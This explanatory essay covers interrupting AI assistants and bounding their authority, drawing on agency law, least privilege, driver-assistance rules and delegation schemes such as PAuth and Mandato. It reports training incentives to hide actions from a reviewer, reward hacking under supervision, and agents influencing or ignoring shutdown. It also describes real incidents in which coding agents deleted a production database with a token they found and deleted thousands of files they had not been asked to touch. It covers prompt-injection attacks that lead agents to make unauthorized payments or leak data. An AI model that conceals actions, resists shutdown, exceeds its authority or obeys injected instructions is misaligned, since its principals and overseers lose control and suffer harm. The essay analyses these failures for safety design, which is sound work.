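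Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training language models. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a coding assistant makes four attempts to fix a bug while a reviewer watches. In two attempts, it lists the commands it is about to run, and the reviewer sees something worrying and stops it, so these attempts score 0. In the other two, it runs the same commands without listing them, finishes and scores 1. The average is 0.5, so training will make the assistant less likely to list its commands, although nobody meant to reward concealment.

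The Q-learning solution has no obvious counterpart in GRPO. At every step, Q-learning can substitute the best next action for the forced one, but GRPO learns from the score of the whole attempt, which already includes the effect of the stop. Although random stops would mostly add noise, longer attempts would encounter more of them, so training would favour finishing quickly.

There is little direct evidence. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the gridworlds as text for language models. Without any training on the task, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 for safety in the off-switch environment, where the maximum is about 40. Its written reasoning showed that it scored well because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect and walked straight into it. It then concluded that the object "must have been picked up". The score therefore doesn't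 show how the model would treat a switch it understood.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models with GRPO in a different environment, where a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. Training raised the models' observable reward well above their score on a hidden measure that always counted the penalty. The gap persisted in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. This makes it plausible that GRPO would also teach a language model to disable a switch, but they did not test this by training models in the off-switch environment.

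There is better evidence about a more ordinary kind of interruption, in which the software cuts off a language model's answer during training because it exceeds the maximum length. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, notes that the usual practice is to penalize truncated answers, even though their reasoning may be sound. Leaving these answers out of the training update made training more stable.

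But leaving cut-off answers out of training also changes what the model learns. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that with a limit of 20,000 tokens, models trained this way tended to write longer answers. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), answers grew faster and came closer to the limit as the researchers excluded more of the cut-off ones. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that a model trained with the penalty wrote more concisely.

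These results suggest that both ways of scoring an interruption affect what the model learns. If the cut-off carries a penalty, the model learns to finish before it. If there is no penalty, a failing attempt scores better by running into the cut-off than by finishing, which is a mild form of the incentive to provoke interruption. However, a length limit differs from a person pressing a button, and the model has no way to disable it. Longer reasoning may also simply help the model with the task.

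A third option is to let the interrupted attempt continue. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal to continue the attempt in simulation, so that the agent's reward does not depend on the interruption. This should be practical for many narrow assistants. A coding assistant usually trains on a disposable copy of a project, so the developer could stop the assistant, check that it stopped, then resume from a checkpoint and score the finished work.

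### Interruptions that the agent can foresee

Yudkowsky (2017) points out in *Interruptibility* that safe interruptibility affects only what a system learns after an actual interruption, so even a perfect fix of this kind wouldn't help if the system can foresee one. Language models can foresee an interruption from text alone. An email assistant might read that its owner plans to shut it off at five, and act on that the first time it sees such a message. Training that rewards finished tasks, even if it never included an interruption, could also explain why some agents in the tests by Biyani and colleagues put unfinished work ahead of a verified stop request, though the tests don't establish the cause.

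An agent should sometimes plan for interruptions rather than act as though none will come. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that is switched off every night at 2 a.m. It should prepare for the shutdown without resisting it, which they suggest may need a completely different solution. A coding assistant that ignored the possibility of being stopped would have no reason to split a database migration into batches.

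*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent approach, which trains agents to be indifferent to how long a run lasts. The reward function penalizes an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while still doing the task well within each run. An agent with no preference for longer runs has little reason to give something up to get one.

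*Towards shutdownable agents* tested language models in a new setting where they could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. The paper reports that training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards. The training method also worked with A2C, the algorithm that had learned to press the button in 2017. A2C agents trained this way scored 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward.

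Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The usefulness result does not settle whether this is true, because it measures only how well an agent does within a run of a given length. Someone who needs a report finished may also care a lot about whether the assistant picks the long run or the short one. The trained language models still chose to influence shutdown more than a fifth of the time, which is far too often for training to replace a stop that the assistant can't control.

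## What it means for authority to be bounded

The ability to stop an assistant helps only if someone has time to use it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's main database in nine seconds, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. Limits on authority apply before an assistant acts, so they can prevent harm that happens too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

### Ability, permission, authority and benefit

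People often confuse what an assistant can do, what its permissions allow, what its principal authorized and what would serve the principal. Suppose Maria tells an email assistant to archive her old newsletters. Her account settings let it archive and delete messages but not send them. The table shows how these four things can differ. "Able" means the model could carry out the action if nothing blocked it.

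| Possible action | Able | Permitted | Authorized | Serves Maria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter she has read | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Archive a newsletter whose small print has a deadline she needs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Delete an expired advertisement | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Send a client a reply she would have liked | yes | no | no | yes |

Developers can test the assistant's ability, and anyone with access to the settings can look up its permissions. Its authority depends on what Maria communicated to it. Benefit depends on how things turn out, which she and the assistant may not know in advance. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that security has to cover what an agent is allowed to do as well as what it computes, because agents now change code, block network traffic and revoke passwords on someone else's behalf.

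### Actual authority

Agency law has a well-developed test for whether a human agent was authorized. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, states it in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of its summary of American common law. An agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to act that way, and the belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to it. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* divides the test into whether the belief is reasonable and whether it rests on something the principal said or did.

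For example, if an office manager tells a clerk to order more printer paper, the clerk may order the usual paper from the usual supplier. If he also orders a new printer because the current one is old, he might sincerely expect the manager to be pleased, but nothing she said or did supports that belief.

Actual authority can also end partway through a task, either when the principal revokes it and the agent has notice, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree. An assistant told to delete an old backup loses the authority to do so if it finds that the original files are damaged, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction. Similarly, the assistant may archive Maria's newsletter with the deadline in it only as long as it has no reason to think she needs it.

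The notice requirement is hard to apply to an AI assistant. If Yue's harness held back her messages, the model had no notice of them. A model that has lost an instruction through compaction may also hold a belief that fits all the text it still has. It makes more sense to treat the model and harness together as the agent, and count an instruction as received once the harness has it. Otherwise, a developer could widen an assistant's authority by giving it a worse memory. This is a proposal for judging assistants, since the legal test was written for persons.

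Agency law also separates an agent's duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit from its duty to act only within its actual authority. An agent that exceeds its authority breaches the second duty even if it meant to help the principal.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, lost the production database its customers relied on, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent responsible was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate testing environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

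To do so, it used a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. According to Railway, the company that hosted the database, the agent found the token on the user's machine and used it to send Railway a deletion command (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's system carried out the command immediately. A summary on bubbles.town adds that someone had created the token to manage web domains and that the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task.

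The agent's permissions therefore allowed it to delete the volume, but nobody had authorized the deletion. Chandler reports that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Even without that rule, a routine task in staging would have given it no reason to think the company wanted its production data deleted.

Giving the agent access to a machine with the token on it did not authorize every operation that the token permits, though someone might object that PocketOS accepted that the agent might use the token. A plumber who finds car keys in a kitchen drawer has no authority to drive the car, because finding the keys doesn't show him whether the owner wants him to. Leaving a token in a readable file is careless, which may affect who should pay for the damage.

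Railway's server, however, could check only the token. Under a related idea in agency law, apparent authority, an agent without actual authority can sometimes bind its principal if something the principal did leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent is authorized. This protects outsiders who cannot see the principal's private instructions. Similarly, the server's acceptance of the token shows that the request looked legitimate from outside, but not whether PocketOS had authorized it.

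When Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, asked the agent to explain itself, it replied in part, "you never asked me to delete anything". That was true, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Dykstra notes that a model may compose its explanation afterwards, and that the explanation may not match the process that produced the action. The task and the instructions are enough to show that the agent overreached.

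Railway recovered the data. It already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind, and it now applies the same delay to delete commands from programs. The delay makes such a deletion recoverable, but an agent that sends the command without being asked still exceeds its authority.

### Least privilege

A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. Railway offered tokens restricted to one project and environment, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest token to create in its interface had more access than the work required.

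Restricting the token would have followed the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder described the principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of their examples of differing authority is an airline, where a reservation agent can make bookings and can cancel them for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for the flights she is responsible for. Keeping the list from the reservation agent limits the damage that he or his software could do by mistake. It also leaves fewer people and programs to investigate if a list leaks.

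*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to AI agents at five levels. An assistant that summarizes invoices might see only a mail-reading tool and use it only when the current step needs it. Its searches might cover only the invoice folder, and the harness might remove bank details before passing the results to the model. If the assistant starts a helper to add up the totals, the helper might receive only the figures.

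Least privilege cannot guarantee that an assistant stays within its authority. Yue's agent only needed to read mail while it prepared suggestions, so withholding permission to delete would have prevented the incident. But once she approved some of the suggestions, the agent would have needed that permission. Unless the harness could restrict deletion to the approved messages, the safety of her other mail would again have depended on the model deleting only what she had approved.

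Permissions also have to account for ways to obtain more permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user, O'Hara, could gain access to a file. Answering this requires checking whether he has access now, whether he can change the file's access settings, whether he can change who is allowed to change them, and so on. An inventory of the PocketOS agent's intended access might have listed only staging, but the agent could read a file containing a key to production. For an assistant to be unable to widen its own limits, those limits must hold even if it uses every credential and setting it can reach.

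### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a permission it needs. *The Confused Deputy* tells what Hardy calls "a nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, which rented out time on its computers. It kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging information, and one customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the company's billing records.

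The customer had no authority to change that file, and Tymshare had given the compiler its permission for a different purpose. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted for two parties and could not indicate whose authority it was using for each file.

Hardy considers having the compiler reject certain file names, but it would need a list of every sensitive file, including files created after it was written. Some customers might also have a legitimate reason to write to the directory. He prefers to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant access to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging file. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

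An AI assistant can become a confused deputy just by reading. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message, from an outsider, contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was only to read, and the finance agent makes the payment with valid credentials. The agents have used the user's authority to carry out a request from someone who had no authority over the user's money.

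The code Hardy describes for saving debugging information was correct when Tymshare wrote it, but it became unsafe when the company gave the compiler a new permission for another purpose. Similarly, an email assistant that sometimes follows instructions in incoming mail may cause little trouble while it can only sort messages, but it becomes dangerous once its owner connects a bank account. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing an agent's authority whenever it gains a tool.

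### The dimensions of a limit

A principal can limit an assistant's authority along several dimensions. For an assistant that pays a small company's bills, the limits might be as follows:

- **Kinds of action:** it may pay invoices but not change a supplier's bank details.
- **Resources:** it may use one account and pay only suppliers on an approved list.
- **Amounts:** it may spend up to $500 on an invoice and $3,000 in total.
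- **Duration:** its authority ends when it has paid the March invoices, or on 31 March if that comes first.
- **Irreversible effects:** it may prepare any payment, but a person must release those that the bank cannot recall.
- **Further delegation:** it may have another agent read the invoices but may not let that agent pay them.

Delegation tokens and signed mandates can express such limits in a form that software can check, but some limits are harder to state than they look. A token's expiry date is a poor substitute for the end of a task, since the assistant may finish on 10 March while its token works until the 31st. Surapani and colleagues add that a call may be valid as the first step of a task but invalid as the fiftieth, after the work has passed through several agents.

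A rule about irreversible effects requires the assistant or harness to check the circumstances, because the same deletion command is minor if the file has a backup and serious if it is the only copy.

Agency law lets an agent appoint a subagent only if the agent has authority to do so, and makes the agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An AI assistant cannot pay compensation, so responsibility has to rest with a person or company. A sensible further requirement is that a helper never receive more authority than the assistant that started it.

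### Limits on single actions and on totals

The bill-paying assistant has one limit for each invoice and another for the total because neither can replace the other. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a system has a limit on each action but none on the total. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional flight-control software, not AI. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

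During development, Boeing raised the limit on this movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, according to a Seattle Times story copied into the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. But the limit applied to each activation separately. When the pilots used their electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset. If the sensor was still giving a false reading, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds after they released the switches. The American regulator's 2020 review, *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, lists these repeated commands as a separate safety issue.

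On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea after a false sensor reading had repeatedly activated MCAS. All 189 people aboard died, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. Indonesia's official inquiry found that repeated activations, without enough correction by the crew, would move the stabilizer to its maximum deflection (KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, findings reprinted by AirInsight). In its safety assessment, Boeing had considered only a three-second activation, which moves the stabilizer by up to 0.81 degrees, and not repeated false activations, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

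The arithmetic is simple. If activation *i* moves the stabilizer by mᵢ degrees and the pilots then move it back by cᵢ, the displacement after *n* activations is

(m₁ − c₁) + (m₂ − c₂) + … + (mₙ − cₙ)

Suppose each activation moves the stabilizer by the full 2.5 degrees, and the pilots reverse 1.5 degrees of it each time, which also allows MCAS to activate again. After four activations, the stabilizer is 4 degrees from where it started, although MCAS has never exceeded its limit for a single activation.

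Boeing's redesign addressed both the faulty input and MCAS's total authority. MCAS now activates only once for each high-nose event, according to Sassofia (2020). Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that both sensors must agree before it activates and that its overall authority is limited.

An assistant limited to $50 per purchase can still spend $2,000 in 40 purchases, or split a $200 order into four. A limit on total spending solves this only if the principal also controls what resets it. If each new conversation restores the full allowance, an assistant that can start conversations itself has no effective limit. Any helpers the assistant uses must also draw on a shared total, since two helpers with separate $200 budgets can spend $400.

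Information is harder to add up than money. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that is allowed to read its owner's calendar, location, email and contacts. By combining these sources, it could infer relationships that none of them reveals alone. Similarly, an agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but not to email the file's contents to a stranger. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such combinations as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

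### When "clean up my files" authorizes deletion

People rarely specify all six kinds of limit when they ask for help. Someone who says "Clean up my files" states a goal and leaves the assistant to infer its authority. In agency law, actual authority covers the actions that the principal's words name or imply, along with the steps needed to carry them out. Open Casebook gives the example of a mechanic who agrees to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to approve each turn of the wrench, and the request clearly doesn't cover a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering parts falls between these cases. A reasonable mechanic could order ordinary brake pads but should ask before ordering parts that cost more than the car.

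A request to "clean up" a folder can imply deletion. If the folder is full of old installation files, and the principal had the assistant delete similar downloads last month, the assistant can reasonably conclude that she wants these deleted too. If the folder holds drafts of her thesis, she more likely wants them sorted. The assistant should also consider whether it could restore a deleted file, because people usually expect to be consulted before losing something for good.

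When the wording leaves real doubt, the assistant can do the part that is clearly authorized, such as sorting the files and listing those it proposes to delete. It could ask one question about a whole group, such as installation files more than a year old, since asking about 400 files one at a time would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

Even clear authority to delete covers only certain files. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer had told it to copy some files, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten similar jobs had gone well, but on the eleventh the agent was deleting a test copy in which 614 folders pointed to the developer's working files. It followed the pointers and deleted about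 55,550 files, when the developer had wanted only about 7,300 of them deleted.

An agent can exceed its authority without intending to. This agent may have thought all of these files were copies, but its instructions protected the originals, and a careful agent would have checked for pointers before deleting whole folders.

### Harmless overreach

In Zhang and colleagues' invented case, the agent deleted only promotions from Emily's inbox. It still overreached, because authority depends on what the principal had conveyed when the agent acted, rather than on the harm, which becomes clear only later. One of the promotions might have contained a voucher that Emily meant to use, and she could have lost something important if the agent had done the same in a different inbox.

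A limit also lets the principal predict what an assistant will do. If the assistant may exceed the limit whenever it expects a good result, the principal is relying on the assistant's judgment again, and the limit gives no protection when that judgment is wrong. Treating harmless cases as overreach also helps in practice, because Emily can remove the agent's permission to delete after losing a few advertisements, before it deletes something she needs.

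Emily might be glad that the promotions are gone. Agency law allows a principal to ratify an unauthorized act, which means accepting it afterwards as if she had authorized it. But ratification doesn't show that the agent had good grounds to act at the time. If Emily wants the same thing done next week, she can authorize it.

Strict limits sometimes block actions that an assistant's owner would want. Suppose an assistant that may only sort mail reads that a $900 subscription will renew in ten minutes, while its owner is asleep. She would probably want it to cancel, but it can only alert her, and she may lose the money. She could avoid this by granting a narrow power in advance, such as permission to cancel any subscription that renews for more than $100, provided she could restart it later.

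## How limits on authority are written and enforced

Interruptibility and bounded authority are mature in driver assistance because designers and regulators have defined much of both in numbers, such as how hard a driver has to turn the wheel to take over and how sharply the system may steer. Designers of software assistants are now trying to write limits that are just as easy to check, but for actions that are much harder to measure.

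### Driver assistance

openpilot is driver-assistance software made by the company comma.ai. The company's documentation page *Safety* sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. In figures, the car needs 0.9 seconds of the strongest steering openpilot allows to move one metre sideways.

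In openpilot, a neural network works out how to steer, but it cannot change the limits on its commands. Those commands pass through a separate circuit board, the panda, which connects openpilot to the car's internal network. As *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains, the panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". Switching on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it, after which the panda stops passing on control commands. The panda also restricts the steering commands themselves. People can therefore swap in a different neural network without weakening the checks. comma.ai allows modified versions of openpilot, but it bans users from its servers if their version disables the checks on excessive steering or fails the safety tests.

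The design assumes that doing nothing is always safe because the driver is supposed to be ready to drive, but a driver may not respond in time. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an article on systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, warns that people can take tens of seconds to respond to a complex situation. A driver may correct a sudden tug on the wheel within 0.9 seconds, but if the driver first has to work out what the car is doing, it could already be in the next lane.

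United Nations regulations impose similar requirements on manufacturers. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, and a 2018 version copied by villanyautosok.hu (2019) states that the driver can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. Regulation 171 covers systems that control both steering and speed. Its original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), includes these rules:

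- Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of effort, about the force needed to hold up a 5 kg weight.
- If the driver brakes harder than the system is braking, the system gives up control of speed until the driver takes a separate action to restore it.
- While keeping a passenger car in its lane, the system may normally produce a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s². The limit for buses and heavy trucks is 2.5 m/s².
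- Sideways acceleration may not change faster than 5 m/s³, averaged over half a second.
- The system is off whenever the driver starts the engine, so permission from an earlier trip does not carry over.

The 2024 text let a car change lanes when the driver ordered or confirmed it, but deferred most of the rules for manoeuvres that the car starts itself. Amendments that became binding on 26 September 2025 filled part of this gap (United Nations, 2025). They cover manoeuvres started by the system and systems that skip some requests to hold the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024). In January 2026 a UN working group endorsed rules that let a car overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, and the road-safety group ETSC called the technology risky (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, 2026). A second series of amendments followed in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from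 WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026).

These changes give the system more authority, so the driver's ability to override it matters more. A driver who ordered a lane change is ready for it, but when the system starts one itself, the driver may have only a few seconds' notice. Under the 2024 text, the driver should get at least three seconds where possible.

### Why "may transfer money" is too broad

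A steering system controls only a few physical quantities, so a few numbers can limit it. A $100 payment can be harmless or disastrous depending on who receives it, so a limit on payments has to cover details such as the recipient as well as the amount.

Most web services handle permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without learning the password. The user approves a scope, a named permission such as "read contacts" or "transfer money", and the service issues the program a token. Whoever holds the token can usually do anything the scope covers.

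Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond OAuth* why OAuth scopes give AI agents too much power. A scope names a type of operation but not its details. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob $100, the bank can only check whether the assistant may make transfers. It doesn't know what amount or recipient the user approved, so it would also accept a transfer of $1,000 to Carol.

The bank could offer narrower scopes, such as "transfer up to $500", but with 40 possible recipients and ten spending bands, it would need 400 scopes for transfers alone. None of them could express "a quarter of my Citi balance", because nobody knows the amount until the assistant has looked up the balance. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can include an exact amount and recipient, but the user then has to approve every step, and people who see too many requests tend to approve them without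 reading.

A spending cap alone does not sufficiently limit an assistant's authority. Sharma and colleagues point out that a $500 cap does not permit an assistant told to pay $100 to pay $499.

The PAuth system treats a user's task, such as "Pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account," as the authorization itself.

1. The user's task goes to both banks. A language model at Chase translates it into the one transfer Chase should expect, which is a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
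2. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed record that shows where the figure came from, and the assistant cannot alter it.
3. The assistant asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and passes on the signed record.
4. Chase checks the signature, the recipient and the arithmetic, then makes the payment. If the assistant had asked for $101, or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user first.

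Chase needs the language model only for the translation. Ordinary code checks the transfer, so a malicious web page that misleads the assistant cannot also make Chase skip the check.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 improper calls, which they created by changing an amount, substituting a tool or skipping a condition. PAuth allowed all the tasks and blocked all the improper calls. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls, which a user would otherwise have had to check one by one. However, PAuth requires every service to have access to a language model and to see the user's task, so a bank might learn more about its customers' plans than it does now.

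### Signed delegations

A service also needs to know whose assistant it is dealing with. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for services to verify that a visitor is an AI agent and to check which person it acts for and what that person has allowed it to do. The method builds on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets people use one account to log in to many services.

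One proposal for delegating authority to an AI agent uses three tokens. An ID token identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and an agent-ID token describes the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and can state what the agent may do and when its authority expires. A service that receives the delegation token can check all three.

The tokens can also show a service what an agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's assistant that logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's own credentials. The portal gives it a patient's full records, including a video. The assistant can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without using the video. If its token had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

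*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) sets out in more detail what a signed authorization should contain and how software should apply it. Mandato is a proxy, a program that sits between the assistant and its tools, much as the panda sits between openpilot and the car. Without using a language model, it checks every tool call against a signed mandate, refuses anything the mandate does not cover and logs each decision.

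The tools accept connections only from the proxy, so the assistant can't bypass it. If PocketOS's hosting company had worked this way, the token the coding agent found would not have been enough to delete the database. Mandato is unfinished, however, and Racioppi has published a plan for testing it but no results.

### A mandate for paying bills

Suppose Dana owns a bakery and wants an assistant to pay its March invoices, spending no more than $3,000. Following Racioppi's design, she could sign this mandate:

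| Field | Dana's mandate |
|---|---|
| Identifier | bakery-bills-march |
| Principal | Dana, as owner of the bakery |
| Agent | her assistant, identified by a cryptographic key and its model version |
| Scope | the four grants listed below |
| Conditions | only from the bakery's own server, for the stated purpose "March invoices" |
| Validity | 1 to 31 March |
| Delegation | one helper, which may only read invoices |
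| Signature | Dana's digital signature, which covers all the fields above |

Each grant names a tool and sets constraints on its inputs. It also has an oversight class, which is "auto" (go ahead), "confirm" (ask a person) or "forbid", and it can include a quota. Dana's four grants are:

- **Reading:** open files in the invoice folder. Auto.
- **Routine payments:** pay up to $500 to a bank account on her list of suppliers. Auto, with a monthly total of $2,000.
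- **Large payments:** pay more than $500 and up to $1,000 to an account on the same list. Confirm, with a monthly total of $1,000.
- **Supplier details:** change a supplier's bank account. Forbid.

Mandato attaches quotas to individual grants. If Dana wrote $3,000 into both payment grants, the assistant could spend $6,000, so she splits the total between them. She also lists account numbers instead of names, because a fraudulent invoice can combine a familiar name with a stranger's account.

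By 20 March, the assistant has made $1,700 in routine payments and no large ones. It then makes four requests, in this order:

| Request | What the proxy finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $240 to the flour mill | Listed account, and routine payments would reach $1,940 | Permit |
| $600 to the oven repairer | Listed account, but the amount needs confirmation | Ask Dana |
| $310 to the electricity company | Listed account, but routine payments would reach $2,250 | Deny |
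| $45 to a new packaging firm | Account not on the list | Deny |

The proxy holds the $600 payment until Dana decides, and shows it to her next to the part of the mandate that requires her approval. If she had made the large-payment grant cover smaller amounts too, the proxy would have asked her about the electricity bill instead of refusing it. The $45 payment would have fit within the $60 left for routine payments. The proxy does not try to judge whether the packaging firm is genuine. Dana can add the firm to a new mandate if she wants to pay it.

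### Narrowing at each handover

Dana's assistant may hand some of the reading to a helper. Under Mandato, the assistant can issue the helper a mandate, which must stay within Dana's. The helper's mandate cannot add grants, drop conditions or last longer than Dana's, and it cannot make an action automatic if Dana's requires confirmation. The proxy checks every mandate in the chain.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses the same rule in mathematical form. An agent's scope has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When one agent hands work to another, software outside both models combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

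S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what both scopes contain, while ∪ keeps everything in either. A helper can therefore never have more permissions or fewer prohibitions than the assistant that delegates to it. For example, Dana's assistant may read and pay, using the invoice folder and the bank account, and the helper's role is to read and send messages, using the invoice folder and a mailbox. The helper may then only read the invoice folder. It cannot pay because its role does not include paying, and it cannot send messages because the assistant had no authority to send them.

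Muruaga adds a delegation budget with six ceilings. They limit how many times agents can pass work on, how much total damage their actions could do, how many irreversible effects they may cause, how sensitive their data may be, how far they may combine domains, and how much computing they may use. An agent cannot raise a ceiling, and any agent it passes work to starts with the parent's usage already counted against its own budget.

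The organization that sets up the system scores each resource's potential damage from 0 to 1. Suppose the ceiling is 1, the bank account scores 0.6 and the assistant has already used 0.5. A helper then has at most 0.5 left, so it cannot use the bank account even if the account is within its scope. Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from one handover to the next.

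The proof covers only a single chain of agents, so helpers working in parallel still need a shared total. Racioppi lists how quotas should work under delegation as one of Mandato's open design questions.

### Translating sentences into rules

Most people would describe an assistant's limits in a sentence rather than a table of permissions. South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn that description into rules, which the user then corrects and approves. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the directories about "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of financial folders. The model lists the project's directories and blocks one called "financials2023". This could fail if the user keeps a budget in a folder called "misc", since the model may not block it and a hurried user may not notice.

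To reduce this risk, South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on resource limits, which software can list and check, and using plain-language task limits only as a supplement. They leave for later work the question of how reliably models translate such instructions.

Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much authority even when the request is clear. An assistant can also state its understanding of a task before starting. They argue that most translation errors will lead to an unnecessary question instead of a wrong payment, because PAuth asks the user about any unexpected call.

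This last reply works when the service and the assistant interpret the task differently. If a user has two suppliers called Hill and both models pick the wrong one, the payment will match what the bank expects and go through. PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully, so it does not protect against this mistake.

Even a precise rule can permit a mistake. If the flour mill sends the same $240 invoice twice, both payments could satisfy every condition in Dana's mandate. Racioppi acknowledges that a mandate limits authority but cannot supply judgment.

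### Harmful combinations of permitted steps

Muruaga uses a list of prohibited combinations of actions to stop an agent from, for example, reading a confidential file and then emailing it to a stranger. Software outside the model records which types of action the agent has taken and refuses any step that would complete a prohibited combination.

Muruaga tested this on InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents that use tools. With the full list, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The proof that the method works assumes that the list is complete.

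An attacker can also add steps, for example by getting an agent to read a confidential file, copy its contents into another document and send that document to a colleague. The list of pairs missed this sequence, but a rule against the three steps in that order caught it. An attack split between two sessions succeeded because the record of past actions starts over with each session.

Muruaga replies that the lists are manageable. The test domains needed three to nine prohibited pairs and at most eight longer sequences. The number depends on how many outcomes the organization wants to prevent, not how many tools the agent has. That makes a list easier to maintain, but someone still has to think of each harmful outcome in advance.

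Other attacks needed only one permitted step, such as a payment to the wrong person. Of the 510 InjecAgent attacks that tried to do harm directly, 60.4% still succeeded. Stopping these requires checks on details such as amounts and recipients, which Mandato and PAuth provide. Muruaga designed the system to work alongside such checks. Using either alone would be unwise for an assistant that handles money.

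### Revocation that arrives late

If Dana becomes suspicious, she can sign a revocation, but it has no effect until the proxy receives it. Mandato handles a lost connection by setting a maximum age for the proxy's list of revoked mandates. Once the list is older than that, the proxy refuses every request.

With a maximum age of five minutes, the assistant could keep making payments for up to five minutes after Dana revoked its mandate. An agent can do serious damage in less time than that; the one that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A shorter maximum would reduce the delay, but then even a brief network fault would halt legitimate work.

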